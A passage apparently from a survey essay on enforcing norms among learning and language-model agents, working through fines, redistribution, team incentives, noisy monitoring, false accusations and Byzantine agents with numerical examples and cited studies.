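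In another experiment, managers oversaw four workers from a different model family. The workers contributed in 91% to 100% of cases, while average spending on punishments and rewards was zero. The threat of punishment may have been enough, as in the best case of the worked game, but the workers could also have been responding to messages. The paper's earnings figures do not settle the effect on welfare. Five agents that contribute everything for 20 rounds, with no sanctions, should earn 3,200 tokens, or 1,200 more than if they had kept their endowments, but the paper reports a gain of 1,520 for the group.

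*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested central sanctions in a simulated market where two firms, run by language models, chose how much of several goods to produce. The firms could raise prices by specialising in different goods. In one condition, the prompt prohibited collusion. In another, a program looked for evidence of collusion in public market data and applied sanctions from a published list. Each condition had 90 runs. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without any rules and in 5.6% with enforced sanctions, while the written prohibition alone brought no reliable improvement.

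The main outcomes in that study describe market structure, so they do not show how total welfare changed. Collusion is profitable for the firms, so successful enforcement would normally lower their combined profit and benefit buyers through lower prices. A welfare measure that covered only the agents would count the lower profit as a loss and omit the buyers' gain.

Agents can also write their own rules. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents sharing a resource proposed laws as computer code, voted on them and then lived under those that passed. When the resource was abundant, self-government raised the share of communities in which everyone survived by 22.5 percentage points. The advantage disappeared when the resource was too scarce to feed all five, a shortage that better compliance with a harvest limit cannot fix.

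Training language models inside such games would bring them closer to the reinforcement learners of the previous section, because their weights would change with their rewards. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) starts from evidence that standard reinforcement learning often drives agents in social dilemmas towards defection, and instead uses a training method that accounts for how opponents learn. In three two-player games, the resulting agents earned higher collective payoffs and still resisted exploitation by greedy opponents. The gain came from the training method, so it is unclear whether these agents would also learn to punish without wasting payoff.

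## Where the fine goes: waste, transfer and redistribution

Punishment in the worked public goods game destroyed every token it took from the free-rider, so d, the share of the fine that is destroyed, was 1. If someone receives the whole fine, d is 0, and if collecting the fine uses up half of it, d is 0.5.

### Fines that someone receives

In the earlier fine model, with gains spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a harm of 0.8 per violation, net welfare per agent at an expected fine of x is

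W = (1 - x)(x(0.5 - d) - 0.3).

| Expected fine x | Violation rate | W if d = 1 | W if d = 0.5 | W if d = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | -0.300 | -0.300 | -0.300 |
| 0.2 | 80% | -0.320 | -0.240 | -0.160 |
| 0.5 | 50% | -0.275 | -0.150 | -0.025 |
| 0.8 | 20% | -0.140 | -0.060 | 0.020 |
| 1 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If half of each fine is lost (d = 0.5), the formula reduces to W = -0.3(1 - x), so welfare rises steadily with x and is highest when nobody violates. If none of it is lost (d = 0), welfare peaks at 0.02 when x is 0.8, because a higher fine would also deter agents that gain more than the harm they do.

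If d, the share of each fine that is destroyed, is above 0.2, the best policy is to deter every violation. The agent with the most to gain gets 1 from a violation that does 0.8 of harm, which adds 0.2 to total welfare, but a fine of almost 1 on that agent destroys almost d. When d is below 0.2, total welfare is higher if some agents still violate. At d = 0.1, for example, the best expected fine is 0.875, and an eighth of the agents violate.

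A small expected fine of 0.01 still prevents 0.01h of harm per member of the population, where h is the harm per violation, but it now destroys only about 0.01d, where d is the share of each fine that is wasted. A small fine therefore lowers welfare exactly when d exceeds h, which here means when more than 80% of each fine is wasted.

### How the payback rule changes incentives

The model assumes that agents ignore any money they get back. This is reasonable in a large population but not in a group of four. In the worked game, free-riding earns a player 12 tokens more than contributing, so a fine of 14 tokens would deter him if he got none of it back. If the authority divides the fine equally among all four players, he gets back 3.5 tokens and loses only 10.5, which is less than he gains by free-riding.

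| Who receives the fine | Free-rider | Contributors | Group total | Gap between richest and poorest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (No fine) | 44 | 24 each | 116 | 20 |
| Nobody | 30 | 24 each | 102 | 6 |
| All four players equally | 33.5 | 27.5 each | 116 | 6 |
| The three contributors | 30 | 28.7 each | 116 | 1.3 |
| One contributor, as enforcer | 30 | 38 for the enforcer, 24 for the others | 116 | 14 |

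He would have earned 32 by contributing, so equal sharing is the only payback rule in the table under which he keeps free-riding. In a group of N, each agent recovers 1/N of its own fine, so the fine has to be more than N/(N - 1) times the gain from free-riding to deter it. Here that means more than 16 tokens instead of 12. With 100 agents, the correction is only about 1%.

Equally shared fines can discourage free-riding even when everyone is doing it. If all four players free-ride and pay a fine of 20, each gets 20 back and loses nothing. But if one player starts to contribute, he receives 8 from the pot and 15 from the other players' fines, which is 3 more than he had as a free-rider.

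Distributing fines only among compliant players strengthens deterrence as violations spread, because anyone who starts violating loses a share of the fines other violators pay. With a fine of 10, a lone free-rider gains 2. A second would gain 12 but lose 13.3, made up of his own fine of 10 and his 3.3 share of the first free-rider's fine. The group therefore settles on exactly one free-rider.

In this game, the compliant players are also the victims, because each contributor loses 8 when someone free-rides. A fine of 24 would compensate them in full. A larger fine would make them better off when someone broke the norm, so they would have less reason to prevent violations. When the victims are outsiders, such as users misled by deceptive posts, sharing the fine among compliant agents does not compensate the victims.

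An enforcer who keeps the fines has a stronger form of the same conflict of interest. In the table, the enforcer ends with 38 tokens, compared with 32 if everyone complies, so he gains from violations and from accusing people of them. In the fine model, an enforcer maximizing revenue would set the expected fine at 0.5. Half the agents would then violate, and he would collect 0.25 per agent. Total welfare, including his income, would be -0.025. Everyone else's combined welfare would be -0.275, barely better than the -0.3 they would have without enforcement. Köster and colleagues' foraging agents also profited from punishing, but only when the target was a marked violator.

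### When only the group's output is visible

All of these rules require someone to know who broke the norm. Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied groups in which each member's effort is hidden, so pay can depend only on their joint output. A sharing rule balances the budget if it divides exactly that output among the members. When output rises smoothly with each member's effort, no balanced sharing rule makes efficient effort an equilibrium, meaning an outcome where nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, proves this step by step.

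The worked game shows why, if we treat each full contribution as work that costs the worker 20 and adds 32 to output. Four workers produce 128, and if one stops, output falls to 96. To deter this, the shirker's pay has to fall by at least 20. Nobody knows who shirked, so everyone's pay has to fall by at least 20, or 80 in total. But a balanced budget allows total pay to fall only by the missing 32, so at least another 48 has to leave the group.

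Border shows that the problem disappears if the group is willing to throw money away. In this example, each worker could receive 32 if output reaches 128 and nothing otherwise. A worker who shirks while the others work would save 20 in effort but lose 32 in pay, so nobody shirks and the group never has to throw any money away. However, a worker who expects someone else to shirk would be paid nothing for working and does best to shirk too. There is therefore a second equilibrium in which nobody works.

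Holmström concluded that a team needs a principal, such as the owner of a firm, to run a pay scheme that doesn't balance the budget. He suggested that this gives firms with partly separate owners and workers an advantage over partnerships that share all their output. If the principal keeps whatever the workers forfeit, society loses nothing, but the principal gains from failure, like the enforcer above. In the example, the principal would collect 96 if one worker shirked. That worker nets only 12 by working, so the principal could profitably bribe him to shirk.

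According to VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm*, a harsh group penalty fails when the link between effort and output is uncertain. Bad luck would then cost a hard-working team its pay. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, finds that the penalty does not generally work for risk-averse agents either. He proposes a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one agent when output is low. If the spared agent is chosen at random and receives what the others lose, the budget balances and the risk of punishment deters shirking. This lottery would not deter a standard reinforcement learning agent, which ignores risk.

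Better measurement of output can remove the conflict without directly revealing anyone's effort. *Joint Production in Teams* considers output with several measurable dimensions, such as quantity and quality. If each of n agents chooses a single level of effort, a balanced and efficient rule almost always exists when the number of dimensions is greater than n/(n - 1), and generally does not exist otherwise. Two dimensions meet this condition for any team of three or more, but one never does. Extra dimensions probably help because different people's shirking affects them differently, which helps to narrow down who shirked.

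### Taxing below-average contributions

If an authority can see each contribution, it can balance the budget and still give everyone a reason to contribute. Falkinger (1996), in *Efficient private provision of public goods by rewarding deviations from average*, proposed that the government reward contributions above the mean and penalise those below it. An agent that contributes c when the group mean is m receives

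β(c - m),

where β sets the strength of the incentive and a negative amount is a tax. Deviations from a mean always add up to zero, so the rewards and taxes do too.

In the worked game, each token a player contributes returns 0.4 to him from the pot. Under this scheme it also improves his transfer by 0.75β, because it raises his own contribution by 1 and the group mean by 0.25. He therefore gains by contributing if 0.4 + 0.75β is greater than 1, which means β must be above 0.8. At β = 0.9, a lone free-rider pays 13.5 and ends with 30.5, less than the 32 he would have had by contributing fully. Each contributor receives 4.5 and ends with 28.5, and the group total stays at 116. When everyone contributes fully, there are no transfers.

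This is arithmetically the same as charging β for each missing token and sharing the fines equally. At β = 0.8, a full free-rider's fine is 16, the threshold found above. Since β already accounts for the part of the fine that the payer gets back, the scheme works even if people understand that their own taxes finance the rewards, as Falkinger points out.

*A Simple Mechanism for the Efficient Provision of Public Goods* (Falkinger, Fehr, Gächter and colleagues, 2000) reports a large series of experiments on the scheme. It produced large efficiency gains as soon as it was introduced, in many different settings. Predictions that assumed each player maximised their own earnings were also fairly accurate. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, the gains from punishment took several rounds to appear. The tax probably produced gains faster because the group keeps the money and players can work out the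 consequences of free-riding in advance.

The scheme can increase inequality when agents start with different amounts. Suppose one player has 10 tokens, the other three have 2 each, and all four contribute everything. Each receives 6.4 from the pot. At β = 0.9, the rich player then receives another 5.4 and each poor player pays 1.8, so the rich player ends with 11.8 and each poor player with 4.6. The tax transfers tokens from the poor players to the rich one even though everyone complied fully. An authority could instead compare the share of tokens each player contributes, but it would need a stronger incentive for the rich player, because each token is a smaller share of that player's total.

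### Learned payback rules

DeepMind researchers studied this problem with the same unequal endowments. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, had groups of four people play a public goods game under different rules for dividing the pot. The multiplier was again 1.6. The table works out what players earn in one round under three of these rules:

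| Pot divided | Rich player, all contribute fully | Each poor player, all contribute fully | Rich player who alone gives nothing | Poor player who alone gives nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 6.4 | 6.4 | 12.4 | 7.6 |
| By amount contributed | 16 | 3.2 | 10 | 2 |
| By share of endowment contributed | 6.4 | 6.4 | 10 | 2 |

Splitting the pot in proportion to the amount each player contributes makes it worthwhile for everyone to contribute but leaves the rich player with five times as much as the others. Splitting it in proportion to the share of endowment each contributes makes the players equal, but the rich player does better by keeping his coins. The 756 participants in the first experiment behaved much as these payoffs suggest. Rich players' contributions fell over time when the pot was split equally and rose when it was split by amount. When it was split by share of endowment,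 poor players quickly learned to contribute, but the rich player's contributions stayed flat, which limited the size of the pot.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to find a rule that would win votes. They trained it on simulated players that imitated human choices, and tested it on 2,508 new participants, who played under two rules and then voted between them. The learned rule won 66.2% of votes against equal division, 60.8% against division by amount and 54.5% against division by share of endowment. It mostly divided by share of endowment, but returned almost nothing to players who gave less than about half of theirs. This acts as a penalty for free-riding that destroys no coins, because the other players receive what the free-rider does not.

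Koster and colleagues report that the rule balanced total surplus and equality well, although it was trained to win votes. A second learned rule was trained on simulated players that maximised their own earnings. When endowments were unequal, it paid mainly the three poor players, and the rich player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off, including the poor players. Overall, 57.2% of another 736 participants preferred the first rule, which was trained on imitations of people. When endowments were equal, the two rules were about equally popular.

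### Taxes on agents that learn

Redistribution can reduce output even when the authority pays back all the money. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) trained a tax planner alongside four or ten agents that gathered wood and stone, traded, and built houses. The planner set income tax rates for each of ten simulated years, and all the revenue went back to the agents in equal shares. With four agents, each one gets back a quarter of the tax it pays, so at a 40% rate it loses only 30% of an extra coin it earns.

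Nothing disappears here, so d is 0, but the tax falls on useful work instead of norm violations. The agents always produced the most without taxes, so no tax was best by total output alone, but their incomes were also the most unequal. In an earlier version of the work, *The AI Economist* (2020), the learned taxes raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11%. On objectives that gave weight to equality, the planner outperformed a standard formula for optimal taxes developed by the economist Emmanuel Saez. With four agents, the improvement was 12% on the product of equality and productivity, and 8% on a sum of utilities that gave more weight to low earners. With ten agents, the improvements were 8.6% and 2%.

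High earners also avoided some tax by moving income between years so that more of it fell into brackets with low rates. A tax on one agent could hurt others that never paid it. When the rate on high incomes rose, the most skilled builder bought fewer materials, the price of materials fell, and the two least skilled agents earned less. A fine on a productive violator could likewise reduce its suppliers' income, and a comparison of fines paid and received would not show that loss.

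Zheng and colleagues gradually introduced labour costs and then taxes, because agents that met high costs before they had learned to earn might stop exploring. The same risk appeared in *NormGym*, where heavily penalised agents learned to wait.

More recent planners face the same trade-off. In *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025), a planner taxed four learning agents without seeing how skilled they were at building. A rival method raised equality but markedly reduced productivity, and scored lower on the product of the two. *TaxAgent* (2025) used a language model as the planner and reports a better outcome than the Saez formula, with more equality and little loss of productivity. A different weighting of equality against output could reverse either ranking.

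### Rewards, side payments and inequality

A planner can also pay agents to comply. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review of learned economic rules, describes a planner that could reward or penalise players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, at a cost to itself. It first learned to reward cooperation, then switched to penalising defection as cooperation spread. The switch saves money because the cost of rewards grows with the number of cooperators, while penalties are needed only for the remaining defectors.

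Agents can make such payments to one another without a planner. *History Matters* (2026) trained two simple reinforcement learning agents that took turns needing each other's cooperation. After 5,000 episodes without payments, both refused to help. With payments allowed, each agent helped on all ten of its turns. The payments moved reward between the agents without reducing their combined total, so the pair kept any gain from cooperation. In larger groups, some agents might leave the paying to others, as they do with punishment.

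No one receives an internal penalty, but it can change both total welfare and its distribution. Woodgate and Ajmeri (2025), in *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour*, trained agents to gather berries when some had access to more berries than others. An agent received an internal reward or penalty depending on whether its action improved a chosen measure of the group's well-being. The Gini index in the table runs from 0, when all agents have the same amount, towards 1, when one agent has everything.

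| What agents care about besides their own reward | Gini index | Berries held by the poorest agent | Total berries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.43 | 2.06 | 69.12 |
| Total well-being | 0.48 | 1.96 | 77.14 |
| The worst-off agent | 0.42 | 2.09 | 79.51 |
| Equality | 0.38 | 3.23 | 65.82 |
| All of these combined | 0.37 | 2.81 | 78.64 |

Agents trained on an equality measure reduced inequality but gathered about 5% fewer berries than selfish agents. That measure improves whenever the richest agent loses berries, even if nobody else receives them, so it can reward waste. Agents trained on the combined measure gathered 14% more berries than selfish agents, with slightly less inequality. These are preliminary averages, and small differences, such as that between 0.37 and 0.38, may be due to chance.

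## Imperfect observation of violations

Falkinger's tax works only if the authority knows what each agent contributed. "Partial observability" can refer to three different problems. Agents may see little of the state of their environment, such as how many fish are left in the lake. Enforcers may miss violations. Enforcers may also penalise agents that complied, which are false positives. (Whether players can see one another's earnings, as in some of Alsobay and colleagues' games, is a separate matter.)

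An agent that can't see the relevant state may break a norm without knowing it, and a larger fine won't prevent that. But norms can be more useful when agents see little. Fagundes, Ossowski and Meneguzzi (2014), in *Analyzing the tradeoff between efficiency and cost of norm enforcement*, simulated agents that travel along lanes and know their own positions but not each other's. Norms fix the direction of travel in each lane, so agents can stay out of each other's way without seeing one another.

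### The fine model with mistakes

Suppose enforcers impose a fine F on a violator with probability p and on a compliant agent with probability q. An agent that gains g from violating expects g - pF if it violates and -qF if it complies, so it complies when g is below (p - q)F. False positives weaken deterrence because agents that comply can be fined too.

Agents in the model gain at most 1 from a violation, so deterring everyone requires (p - q)F = 1. All agents then comply, but each still pays an average of qF = q/(p - q) in mistaken fines. If nobody receives the fines, this is also the group's welfare loss per agent, compared with 0.30 without enforcement.

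| Detection rate p | False-positive rate q | Fine needed to deter everyone | Average loss per compliant agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 2.22 | 0.111 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.50 | 0.250 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 5.00 | 0.500 |

Missed violations alone don't reduce total welfare here, because a larger fine makes up for them. When there are false positives, a larger fine also takes more from innocent agents. With a false-positive rate of q = 0.1, full deterrence is barely better than no enforcement at a detection probability of p = 0.5, and worse at p = 0.3. Halving the false-positive rate helps slightly more than raising the detection probability from 0.5 to 0.9.

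The average loss can also be written as 1/(p/q - 1), so it depends only on p/q, the ratio of a violator's chance of being fined to a compliant agent's. When fines are wasted, full deterrence is better than no enforcement only if p/q is above about 4.3.

A designer can improve the ratio by requiring more evidence. Suppose enforcers detect a violation with probability p = 0.5 and wrongly find one with probability q = 0.1. If they check each agent twice, fine it only when both checks find a violation, and make independent errors, p falls to 0.25 and q to 0.01. Enforcers then miss three quarters of violations and need a fine of 4.17, but the average loss drops from 0.25 to 0.042. This works only if agents can pay such a fine and the checks err independently. Two copies of the same language model would probably make many of the same mistakes.

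Redistributing the fines removes the loss to total welfare, but individual agents can still lose. At p = 0.5 and q = 0.1, equal sharing returns 0.25 to every agent, so nine compliant agents in ten gain 0.25 and the tenth loses 2.25. If mistakes are random, each agent's gains and losses roughly cancel over many rounds, but if the detector keeps mistaking the same agent's normal behaviour for a violation, that agent is fined repeatedly. It also has little reason to comply, since compliance hardly changes its chance of a fine.

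Mistakes also make a norm harder to learn. Suppose an agent gains 0.9 from a violation when p = 0.5, q = 0.1 and F = 2.5. Complying is better by 0.1 on average, but the agent is fined 2.5 at random, so it would have to try each action about 850 times before that advantage was twice its standard error. About 110 tries of each would be enough with p = 0.9 and F = 1.25, and one of each with perfect detection.

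Several of the reinforcement learning experiments described earlier avoided this difficulty because their environments detected violations without error. Even with perfect detection, NormGym's agents largely stopped moving. If false positives mainly penalized agents that were taking actions other than waiting, agents would have even more reason to wait.

### Accusations when most agents comply

As compliance rises, a growing share of the accused are innocent. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.1, the shares are as follows:

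| Violation rate | Innocent share of those fined |
|---|---|
| 50% | 17% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 5% | 79% |
| 0% | 100% |

An enforcer who fines only agents that are more likely guilty than not would therefore stop fining once fewer than one agent in six violated the norm. Violations would then become profitable again. García and Wei reach a similar conclusion in *On social sanctions and beliefs*. In their model of a pollution norm, imperfect information makes the expected social sanction lowest when obedience is common.

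*Does ignorance promote norm compliance?* (Groeber and Rauhut, 2009) models inspectors who earn rewards for catching violators. In this model, inspectors who believe few violations are hidden search less, so the chance of detection falls and violations increase.

To keep everyone compliant, enforcers have to go on punishing when they know that the accused are probably innocent.

### Punishment when nobody has cheated

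*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) analyses this problem in a cartel, a group of firms that agree to restrict output to keep prices high. "Welfare" here means the firms' profits, since buyers would be better off if the cartel failed. Each firm sees the market price but not the other firms' output, so a low price may mean that a firm has secretly produced too much or only that demand was weak.

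The firms agree on a trigger price. If the price falls below it, they all spend a fixed number of periods producing what they would without an agreement, and then resume the cartel. A firm that overproduces earns more at once but makes such a price war more likely. In equilibrium, that risk deters every firm from cheating, so only weak demand triggers price wars. The firms know this but still carry them out, because cheating would be profitable if low prices went unpunished.

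Suppose that players in the worked public goods game follow the same scheme but see only a noisy estimate of the pot, and stop contributing for ten rounds whenever the estimate is too small. If the false-alarm rate is 5% per round, they cooperate for 20 rounds on average and then stop for ten. Punishment therefore takes up a third of all rounds, and average earnings fall from 32 tokens per round to 28, even though nobody free-rides during the cooperative rounds.

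An alarm costs each player 80 tokens (ten rounds at 20 instead of the average 28), and free-riding once gains 12. The threat therefore works if free-riding raises the chance of an alarm by more than 15 percentage points. A more informative signal allows a shorter punishment. For patient players in a long game, the shortest punishments that deter free-riding are:

| False alarms per round | Chance that free-riding sets off an alarm | Rounds of punishment needed | Share of rounds lost |
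|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21% | 10 | 33% |
| 5% | 50% | 3 | 13% |
| 5% | 90% | 2 | 9% |
| 1% | 30% | 4 | 4% |

The signal in the last row misses most free-riding but leads to the smallest loss because it produces few false accusations. This fits a general result from Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, which Pearce explains in a passage reproduced in *green porter model and aps1986* (2010). Punishing mildly after a wide range of bad signals is generally less efficient than punishing as severely as possible after a narrow range, because a wide range distinguishes good behaviour from bad less reliably.

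Groups can also recover some of the loss by asking less of their members. In Green and Porter's model, the best scheme has firms give up some profit in normal periods so that price wars can be rarer or shorter. A designer could similarly set a slightly more lenient norm, so that agents gain less by breaking it.

How much more the group can recover depends on whether the signal indicates who cheated. Green and Porter assume that it doesn't, as Holmström does for teams. The firms in Green and Porter's model can therefore only punish everyone at once, and no firm receives the profit that is lost. If the signal pointed to one player, that player could pay a fine to the others, so a false alarm would hurt the suspect without changing the group's total.

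Real groups may do worse than Green and Porter's theory predicts if they never stop punishing. *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion*, a laboratory test of the theory, found that permanent price wars described the players' behaviour better than temporary ones, according to its summary. With a 5% false-alarm rate per round and permanent punishment, a group would spend on average about 80 of the first 100 rounds in punishment.

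### How people punish on poor evidence

Ambrus and Greiner (2011), in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, tested punishments of different severity in long public goods games. In the noisy version, a contributor had a 10% chance of appearing to the others as a free-rider. Harsher punishment raised average net payoffs when information was accurate, but with noise, an ordinary punishment option lowered them, even in the long run. A very severe option left payoffs roughly the same as without punishment, because the gains from extra cooperation only just covered the cost of punishment.

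Welfare follows a similar curve in the fine model. With p = 0.5, q = 0.1 and wasted fines, it falls from -0.30 without a fine to about -0.40 when fines deter 45% of agents, then rises to -0.25 when they deter everyone. Mistakes make moderate penalties more harmful and leave little to gain from severe ones.

People punish too readily when evidence of a violation is weak. In *Punishment despite Reasonable Doubt*, Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni found that players in a public goods experiment were very willing to punish even when they had poor information about what others had contributed. As a result, more of the punishment fell on people who had contributed than when information was accurate. *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (2025) describes a similar problem in models where agents help those with a good reputation. When reputations are inaccurate,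 punishment is more frequent and the group often ends up worse off than if everyone had always defected.

Randomness in the effect of punishment can do harm even when everyone knows who contributed what. In *The cost of noise*, Salahshour, Oberhauser and Smerlak (2022) had 320 people play 20 rounds in groups of four that changed every round. Each player received 10 units per round, and contributions were doubled. In the control group, each unit spent on punishment removed three units from the target. In the noisiest condition, it removed a random amount between zero and six, averaging three.

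| Average per player and round | Fixed effect | Noisiest condition |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 10.1 | 5.6 |
| Spent on punishment | 1.95 | 2.8 |
| Of which on higher contributors | 0.42 | 0.93 |
| Chance of punishing someone | 35% | 53% |

A group that neither contributed nor punished would have earned 10 per player. Players earned 10.1 in the control group, where punishment used up almost the whole gain from cooperation, and 5.6 in the noisiest condition, where it left them far worse off than universal free-riding. Each unit spent on punishment reduced total earnings by four, so the extra spending explains roughly three quarters of the difference, and lower contributions explain the rest.

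A risk-neutral agent would have no reason to react to this noise, because the expected fine was the same. Salahshour and colleagues suggest that undeserved losses made people angry and spiteful, though they did not design the experiment to test this. An agent that maximises average reward should be less vulnerable to this noise than to false positives, which change the expected fine.

People also respond to missed violations differently from the agents in the fine model. Sousa (2010) found that a sanctioning system failed to promote cooperation when enforcement was unlikely. In another experiment, Baumann and Friehe (*Proof beyond a reasonable doubt*) found that potential violators responded strongly to the expected probability of punishment but not to the size of the sanction. If this holds generally, a larger fine can't make up for poor detection when the agents are people, though it can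 in the model.

Changing who decides on punishment can prevent some of these errors. In *Democratic Punishment in Public Good Games with Perfect and Imperfect Observability*, Ambrus and Greiner (2015) report that cooperation and average payoffs were higher when group members voted on whom to punish than when they punished individually. This was true with and without noise, mainly because voting reduced antisocial punishment. Giving all the power to punish to one player, who can still misread a noisy signal, seems to help less than a vote, which combines several players' judgements. In *Monopolizing sanctioning power under noise eliminates perverse punishment*, Fischer and colleagues (2016) found that this arrangement ended the punishment of cooperators but did not increase cooperation.

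### Paying for better observation

Monitoring takes time and computing power, which should also be subtracted when calculating net welfare. *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2016) presents a system in which the agents check one another. Its example is a website with norms about what agents may post. The system does not use fines, because an agent could avoid paying by leaving and rejoining under another name.

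Posting costs one token, and agents can earn tokens by checking other agents' posts. An agent volunteers to check whenever it holds fewer than a set number of tokens, and the system picks one volunteer at random. The checker receives a reward only if it finds a bad post, which the system then discards. The reward is set so that a check earns one token on average. If one post in five is bad, for example, the reward is five tokens.

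In *Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2018), tokens only move between agents and have no value of their own, so they don't enter total welfare. Checkers must show evidence that others can verify with almost no effort, which rules out false positives. The assumption that such evidence is available fails for norms with disputed borderline cases, and the paper refers to a separate design for those.

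The system can have every post checked and stop every bad one if violations are accidental, but perfect enforcement is impossible if they are deliberate. If every bad post were caught, nobody would submit one. Checkers would then never earn a reward, so they would stop checking, and submitting bad posts would become worthwhile again.

The solution is to leave some posts unchecked. Say a good post is worth 1 to its author and a bad one is worth κ > 1 if it survives. If the system checks a share 1 - 1/κ of posts, a bad post survives with probability 1/κ and is also worth 1 on average, so authors are indifferent between the two. The designer picks a tolerable violation rate, say 5%, and pays 20 tokens for each bad post found. The system checks less when the rate falls below 5%, which makes bad posts more attractive, and checks more when it rises above 5%. The designer can set the target as low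 as they like, but not at zero.

Let C be the harm from a published bad post, α the cost of a check, and b the share of posts that are bad by accident. Alechina and colleagues compare total welfare per post:

| Violations | No monitoring | Monitoring | Monitoring is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental | 1 - bC | 1 - b - α | C > 1 + α/b |
| Deliberate | κ - C | 1 - (1 - 1/κ)α | C > κ - 1 + (1 - 1/κ)α |

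If each check costs 0.1 and one post in five is bad, monitoring accidental violations is worthwhile when C is above 1.5. If only one post in a hundred is bad, C has to be above 11, because the agents make a hundred checks for each bad post they stop.

For deliberate violations with κ = 2, the threshold is 1.05. The formula leaves out the harm from unchecked bad posts. At a target of 5%, half of the bad posts go unchecked, and including their harm raises the threshold only to about 1.08. The cost of checking does not fall as violations become rarer, because the share of posts to check depends on the temptation κ, not the target. This cost therefore remains at near-perfect compliance, even though there are no fines.

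In Alechina and colleagues' simulations, the distribution of tokens stays stable with 1,000 agents, but those agents follow fixed rules for volunteering. It is less certain that learning agents would settle at the target. An author who is indifferent between good and bad posts has no reason to choose bad ones exactly 5% of the time, so violations and checks might keep rising and falling in turn.

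Fagundes and colleagues' travellers face fines, which the authority can use to pay for monitoring. They varied the probability of detection from 1% to 13%, with stricter monitoring costing more. With ten agents, the authority's profit (fines minus the cost of monitoring and sanctioning) was highest at 3%. They warn that with so little detection, agents may break the norms often enough to cause serious coordination problems. Profit is a poor guide to the best level of monitoring because the fines are a transfer from the travellers. The best level for total welfare depends on how the cost of enforcement compares with the interference between travellers that it prevents.

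## Byzantine agents and false accusations

Fines could not make every agent comply, even if the authority saw every violation and never fined the wrong agent. A Byzantine agent, which may be faulty, hijacked or hostile, need not respond to a fine, so a larger fine may take more from it without changing its behavior.

### A Byzantine share in the fine model

Suppose that 10% of the agents in the fine model break the norm no matter how large the fine is. Their gains have the same spread as everyone else's, the authority sees every violation, and nobody receives the fines.

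| Fine | Violation rate | Net welfare, all payoffs counted | Net welfare, Byzantine payoffs left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | -0.30 | -0.35 |
| 0.5 | 55% | -0.33 | -0.33 |
| 1 | 10% | -0.13 | -0.08 |
| 2 | 10% | -0.23 | -0.08 |
| 3 | 10% | -0.33 | -0.08 |

A fine of 1 deters every agent that responds to payoff, so only the Byzantine agents, 10% of the population, still violate the norm. Each of them gains 0.5 on average, does 0.8 of harm and loses 1 to the fine, for a net loss of 1.3, or 0.13 per member of the population. Raising the fine to 2 deters no one else and loses another 0.1 per member. A fine of 3 leaves total welfare lower than having no fine.

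If only the harm to others counts, the loss is 0.08 at a fine of 1 and does not change with larger fines. Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer (2006), in *When Selfish Meets Evil*, count costs this way. They argue that Byzantine players could otherwise lower total welfare just by hurting themselves, and that a group has no particular reason to care about malicious players' costs. This argument is convincing for a hostile program but less so for a delivery robot with a broken sensor, whose owner pays the fines and has done nothing wrong.

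Whether a fine improves total welfare can depend on the share of agents that are Byzantine. If total welfare includes every agent's payoff, a fine of 1 reduces it by 1.3 for each Byzantine agent, while having no fine reduces it by 0.3 for every agent in the population. Total welfare is therefore higher without the fine once more than about 23% of agents are Byzantine.

Paying the fines out to other agents shrinks the loss from 0.13 to 0.03 when 10% of agents are Byzantine and the fine is 1. A fine of 0.8 on a Byzantine violator would also compensate its victims in full for as long as the violator can pay, even though the fine would not deter it.

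### Removing the agent or blocking the action

Exclusion and hard restriction can work on an agent that ignores fines. In the public goods example, the contributors could shut a Byzantine free-rider out of the pot, or the experimenter could take his 20 tokens automatically. The table assumes that the pot still grows by a factor of 1.6 when only three players share it.

| Response to the free-rider | Each contributor | Free-rider | Group total per round |
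|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerate him | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| Punish him every round | 22 | 26 | 92 |
| Exclude him from the pot | 32 | 20 | 116 |
| Take his contribution automatically | 32 | 32 | 128 |

The group loses nothing here by excluding him rather than tolerating him, and the contributors earn as much as they would if everyone complied. Exclusion also deters players who do care about payoff. Such a player gains 12 tokens once by free-riding, but then loses 12 in every later round because he is excluded.

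Mistakenly excluding a contributor does more damage than mistakenly punishing one if the exclusion lasts more than two rounds. The punishment destroys 24 tokens once, while the exclusion loses 12 tokens each round. The loss from exclusion would be larger if the excluded agent had a skill that the others lacked.

A hard restriction applies to every agent alike, so no one has to identify the violator, and it prevents the harm instead of responding to it. In the fine model, blocking all violations gives a net welfare of 0, compared with -0.13 for a fine of 1 when 10% of agents are Byzantine. But the designer has to foresee the forbidden action and be able to block it. It is much easier for a platform to cap how often an agent posts than to make deception impossible. A hard restriction also stops violations that would have done more good than harm.

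### The price of malice

Moscibroda and colleagues introduced the price of malice, which measures how much damage Byzantine players do to a group that is already selfish. It is the total cost to the selfish players in the worst equilibrium with b Byzantine players, divided by the total cost in the worst equilibrium with none.

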